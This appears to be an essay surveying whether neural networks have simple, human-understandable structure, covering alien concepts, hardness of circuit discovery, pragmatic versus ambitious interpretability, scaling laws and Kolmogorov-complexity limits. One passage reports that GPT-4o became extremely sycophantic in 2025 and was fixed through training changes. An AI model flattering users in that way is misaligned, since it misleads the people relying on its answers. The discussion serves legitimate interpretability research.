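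Lillicrap and Kording accept that a useful intermediate language may be found, and they suggest a good test for it: whether people could use it to write a powerful network directly, without training. ARC passed a small version of this test. Using the idea behind the five neurons it understood, ARC built a network by hand that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 99% accuracy, which is better than the trained network. But the handmade network has 22 neurons instead of 16, and ARC has not managed to match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one. So people can understand a way to do a task without understanding how a particular network does it.

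### Concepts that people may be unable to grasp

A description could be short when written in the concepts a network uses, yet humans might be unable to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the concepts a machine uses with those humans understand. Some of the machine's concepts will be new to us but learnable with effort or a good explanation. They use the term "alien concepts" for those that no explanation could get across. If a network relies heavily on alien concepts, mechanistic interpretability can't explain it to anyone.

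"A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability" proposes the Principle of Explanatory Optimism as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true. The strong version holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligent system within some class, and the weak version replaces "everything" with "most". The paper leaves it to others to define the class precisely and to prove or refute the principle. It also says that good evidence against the weak version should lead interpretability researchers to reconsider what they work on.

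David Deutsch's conjecture that any sufficiently general mind can understand any other needs an argument beyond his analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, but simulating something doesn't require understanding it. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out every multiplication in a language model and have a complete trace of its calculations, but no explanation of its behaviour.

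Much of the case against Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle is about size. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while people want an explanation that fits in a paragraph. Reading a single terabyte of text at 250 words a minute would take about 1,300 years without a break. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reply that their principle allows people plenty of time, notes and other tools, and that people use an encyclopaedia by looking up the entries they need, without holding all of it in their heads.

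A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 forum post, objects that looking things up doesn't quite solve the problem, because to be certain of the answer to one question about a model, we would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that changes the answer. That seems right about certainty, but it matters less to somebody who only wants an explanation that usually holds.

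None of this shows that any concept is alien. Nguyen's network for multiplication modulo 113 looked patternless until Nguyen ordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms. The pattern might have seemed beyond human understanding to somebody who had never heard of discrete logarithms, but a paragraph is enough to explain them. The description of an alien concept would have to stay long and unmanageable in any terms people could learn, and nobody seems to have found a clear case. One would also be hard to recognise, because an ordinary concept can look the same until somebody explains it.

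We can at least test whether a feature represents a concept people can learn. If people study examples of when the feature is active and can then predict its activity on new examples, they have learned the concept, even if they can't define it. Failure would be weaker evidence that the concept is alien, since people might have succeeded with better examples.

### Circuits that may be too hard to find

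Even if a network contains a small circuit that anyone could understand, finding it may be impractical. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that many versions of the search problem are intractable, even for plain networks without attention heads. On standard assumptions, no method can solve an intractable problem for every network without the time required becoming impractically long as networks get larger. In earlier work, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) argued that this difficulty would remain even if researchers had overcome the many other obstacles to understanding circuits. They also proved that accepting an approximate answer doesn't avoid it.

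*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows why it is difficult to prove that a system doesn't need one of its inputs. Suppose a delivery form asks whether a parcel needs a signature. We can prove that the question matters with two orders that differ only in that response and call for different deliveries, but to prove that it doesn't matter, we have to cover every possible order. When a compact circuit computes the system's output, proving that an input doesn't matter is one of the hardest problems of its type (coNP-complete), even for a single input and a choice of two actions. Proving that a circuit explanation is complete is a problem of the same form, because it means showing that nothing outside the circuit matters.

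Testing on examples is much easier but can give the wrong answer. Simas analysed a classifier that recognises digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce its answers on 510 test images, but 15 were needed to reproduce them on all 4.3 billion possible combinations. Simas could check every combination because the classifier was a decision tree, which uses a series of simple questions to sort inputs into groups with the same answer, so comparing the groups was enough.

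The best reply to the hardness results is that they are about the worst case. They cover even networks designed to be confusing, while trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Many problems that are intractable in the worst case are manageable in practice. But nobody has shown that language models are among the easy cases, and Hadad and colleagues' search for guaranteed circuits was slow even in a small image classifier.

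Researchers can also settle for a working circuit with at least one essential component. Suppose a network has 1,000 components, and we remove them one at a time in a fixed order until none are left. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a component breaks it. We can find such a component in about ten tests by checking the halfway point, then the quarter or three-quarter point, and so on. The circuit just before that removal works and needs that component, but it may also contain hundreds of useless ones. This easy search may therefore return a circuit that is far from simple, even if a simple one exists.

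### The dispute over working from the bottom up

Researchers disagree more about what to do next than about these theorems. Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field should stop expecting to explain large models from their parts. They compare networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing molecules. They argue that if a paragraph could explain a model's behaviour, the model could probably be far smaller. A simplified explanation also leaves out unusual cases, where dangerous behaviour often occurs.

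Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with several disappointing results. A team at DeepMind spent months tracing one ability in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, but the components it found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests, and in March 2025 DeepMind researchers announced that they were making sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start with patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and use these patterns to monitor and change a model.

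The argument about paragraphs rules out a complete account of a large model in a few lines, which hardly anyone expects, but it doesn't rule out short accounts of particular behaviours. The alternative doesn't avoid the problems of interpretation either. Makelov and colleagues showed in GPT-2 that researchers can change a model's output by intervening along a direction that the model doesn't normally use.

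Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on studying. This is encouraging, but the comparison may make interpretability look easier than it is, because people built the training procedure and not the trained network. Potts also acknowledges interpretability's limited record on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, circuit analysis played no part.

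*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points to progress. The circuits in Gao and colleagues' specially trained sparse models have about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, far fewer parts than the name circuit in GPT-2 small, and explain tasks of roughly similar complexity. The post acknowledges that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests. Its author sees this as a reason to keep going, because the tests provide a clear measure to improve on, and hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

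Partial successes are hard to judge without knowing how much of a model they explain. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier forum dialogue, the participants estimate that replacing an induction head with a short program that follows the textbook account exactly would recover 10–20% of what the head contributes to the model's predictions. One participant argues that even 90% wouldn't be enough for a whole model, because GPT-2 small already makes most of the easy predictions that GPT-4 makes. An explanation could therefore cover 90% of GPT-4's performance and leave out everything that makes it more capable. The other replies that the difference probably lies in a few crucial places, which researchers could study directly.

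That exchange seems to get closest to the real disagreement. The sceptic's figure of about 99% is the right kind of standard for ruling out hidden dangers, but far too strict for explaining how a model picks a name. The other participant also expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics", but pointed out that they can't be a complete mess because they contain clean components like induction heads.

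Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to methods that help with specific safety problems and can show measurable progress. The move reflects a judgement about which work will produce results soonest, so it is weak evidence that networks have no simple structure. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six research orientations, each with its own trade-offs, and leave open when mechanistic understanding is necessary.

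### Simple laws above messy circuits

A gas has no simple description molecule by molecule, but its pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that networks are similar. They expect a "learning mechanics" to describe training and overall performance, as physics describes moving objects, and interpretability to complement it, as biology complements physics.

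Their evidence includes scaling laws, which relate a model's average error to the resources that went into training it. A typical law has the form

error = a × C⁻ᵇ,

where C is the amount of computation and a and b are constants. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computation reduces the error by about 11%. The law can be accurate even if every circuit in the model is a tangle, because it averages over all of them. For the same reason, it can't tell us why the model gave a particular answer.

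Lillicrap and Kording had warned against the comparison with gases because gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of its whole history. But they were objecting to a compact model that does what the brain does. Simon and colleagues promise only a theory of coarse statistics that deliberately leaves out detail, so both groups could be right.

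It is less certain that training is simple enough for this. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) compares networks with complex systems in nature, whose many interacting parts organise themselves, and argues that the same features limit our understanding of how networks learn. Simon and colleagues agree that training is complicated, but they think the complexity hides regularities. Unlike most scientists, they know the exact equations of the process they study and can measure every quantity in them.

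### What would count as evidence of no simple structure

A failed search can't prove that no short description exists, and more effort wouldn't fix this in general, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every table (the length of the shortest program that prints it). Suppose one could. Then a second program could use it to go through all tables in order and print the first one that needs more than a million bits. This second program, including the first, might be only 10,000 bits long. It would then be a 10,000-bit description of a table that needs more than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

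The same argument applies to proofs. A short program could search for a proof that some particular table needs more than a million bits to describe, then print that table. If it found one, the program itself would describe the table in fewer than a million bits, contradicting the proof. Within any fixed and reliable system of mathematics, there is therefore a limit to how many bits anyone can prove a particular table needs. We can be almost sure that CIFAR10 labels chosen by rolling dice need a long description, but only because we know how they were chosen.

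Nobody knows enough about what a language model has learned to tell whether some of its behaviour has no simple description at any level. Researchers can still collect evidence at each level, as long as they say which kinds of description they have tried.

| Level | Result that would suggest no simple structure | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nobody can prune, round or split up the weights to shorten them much without changing the answers | A much smaller network gives the same answers |
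| Features | For a fixed error, the dictionary keeps growing in proportion to the amount of text | The features are curves or other shapes that the dictionary can't represent |
| Circuits | For behaviours picked at random, the smallest circuits that searches find include most of the network | A small circuit exists in terms of directions instead of heads or neurons |
| Algorithm | Every proposed procedure fails on inputs beyond those that suggested it | The right procedure uses an idea that nobody has tried |
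| Behaviour | Neither people nor programs can use past answers to predict new ones better than chance | The answers follow a hidden rule, like the output of a cipher |

These results would be more informative with a control. Before searching a network for small circuits, researchers could plant one in a network of the same size and check that their method finds it. Failing to find a small circuit in the original network is evidence that none exists only if the method reliably finds planted ones. A network that memorised random labels would be a useful opposite control, because any method that reports a short and accurate account of that network's answers must be wrong.

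In small networks, researchers can sometimes rule out a whole class of explanations. If they test every set of up to three attention heads on every input and none performs the task, they have proved that no circuit of that size can perform it under the intervention they used. A circuit of four heads, or a simple one made of different parts, might still perform the task.
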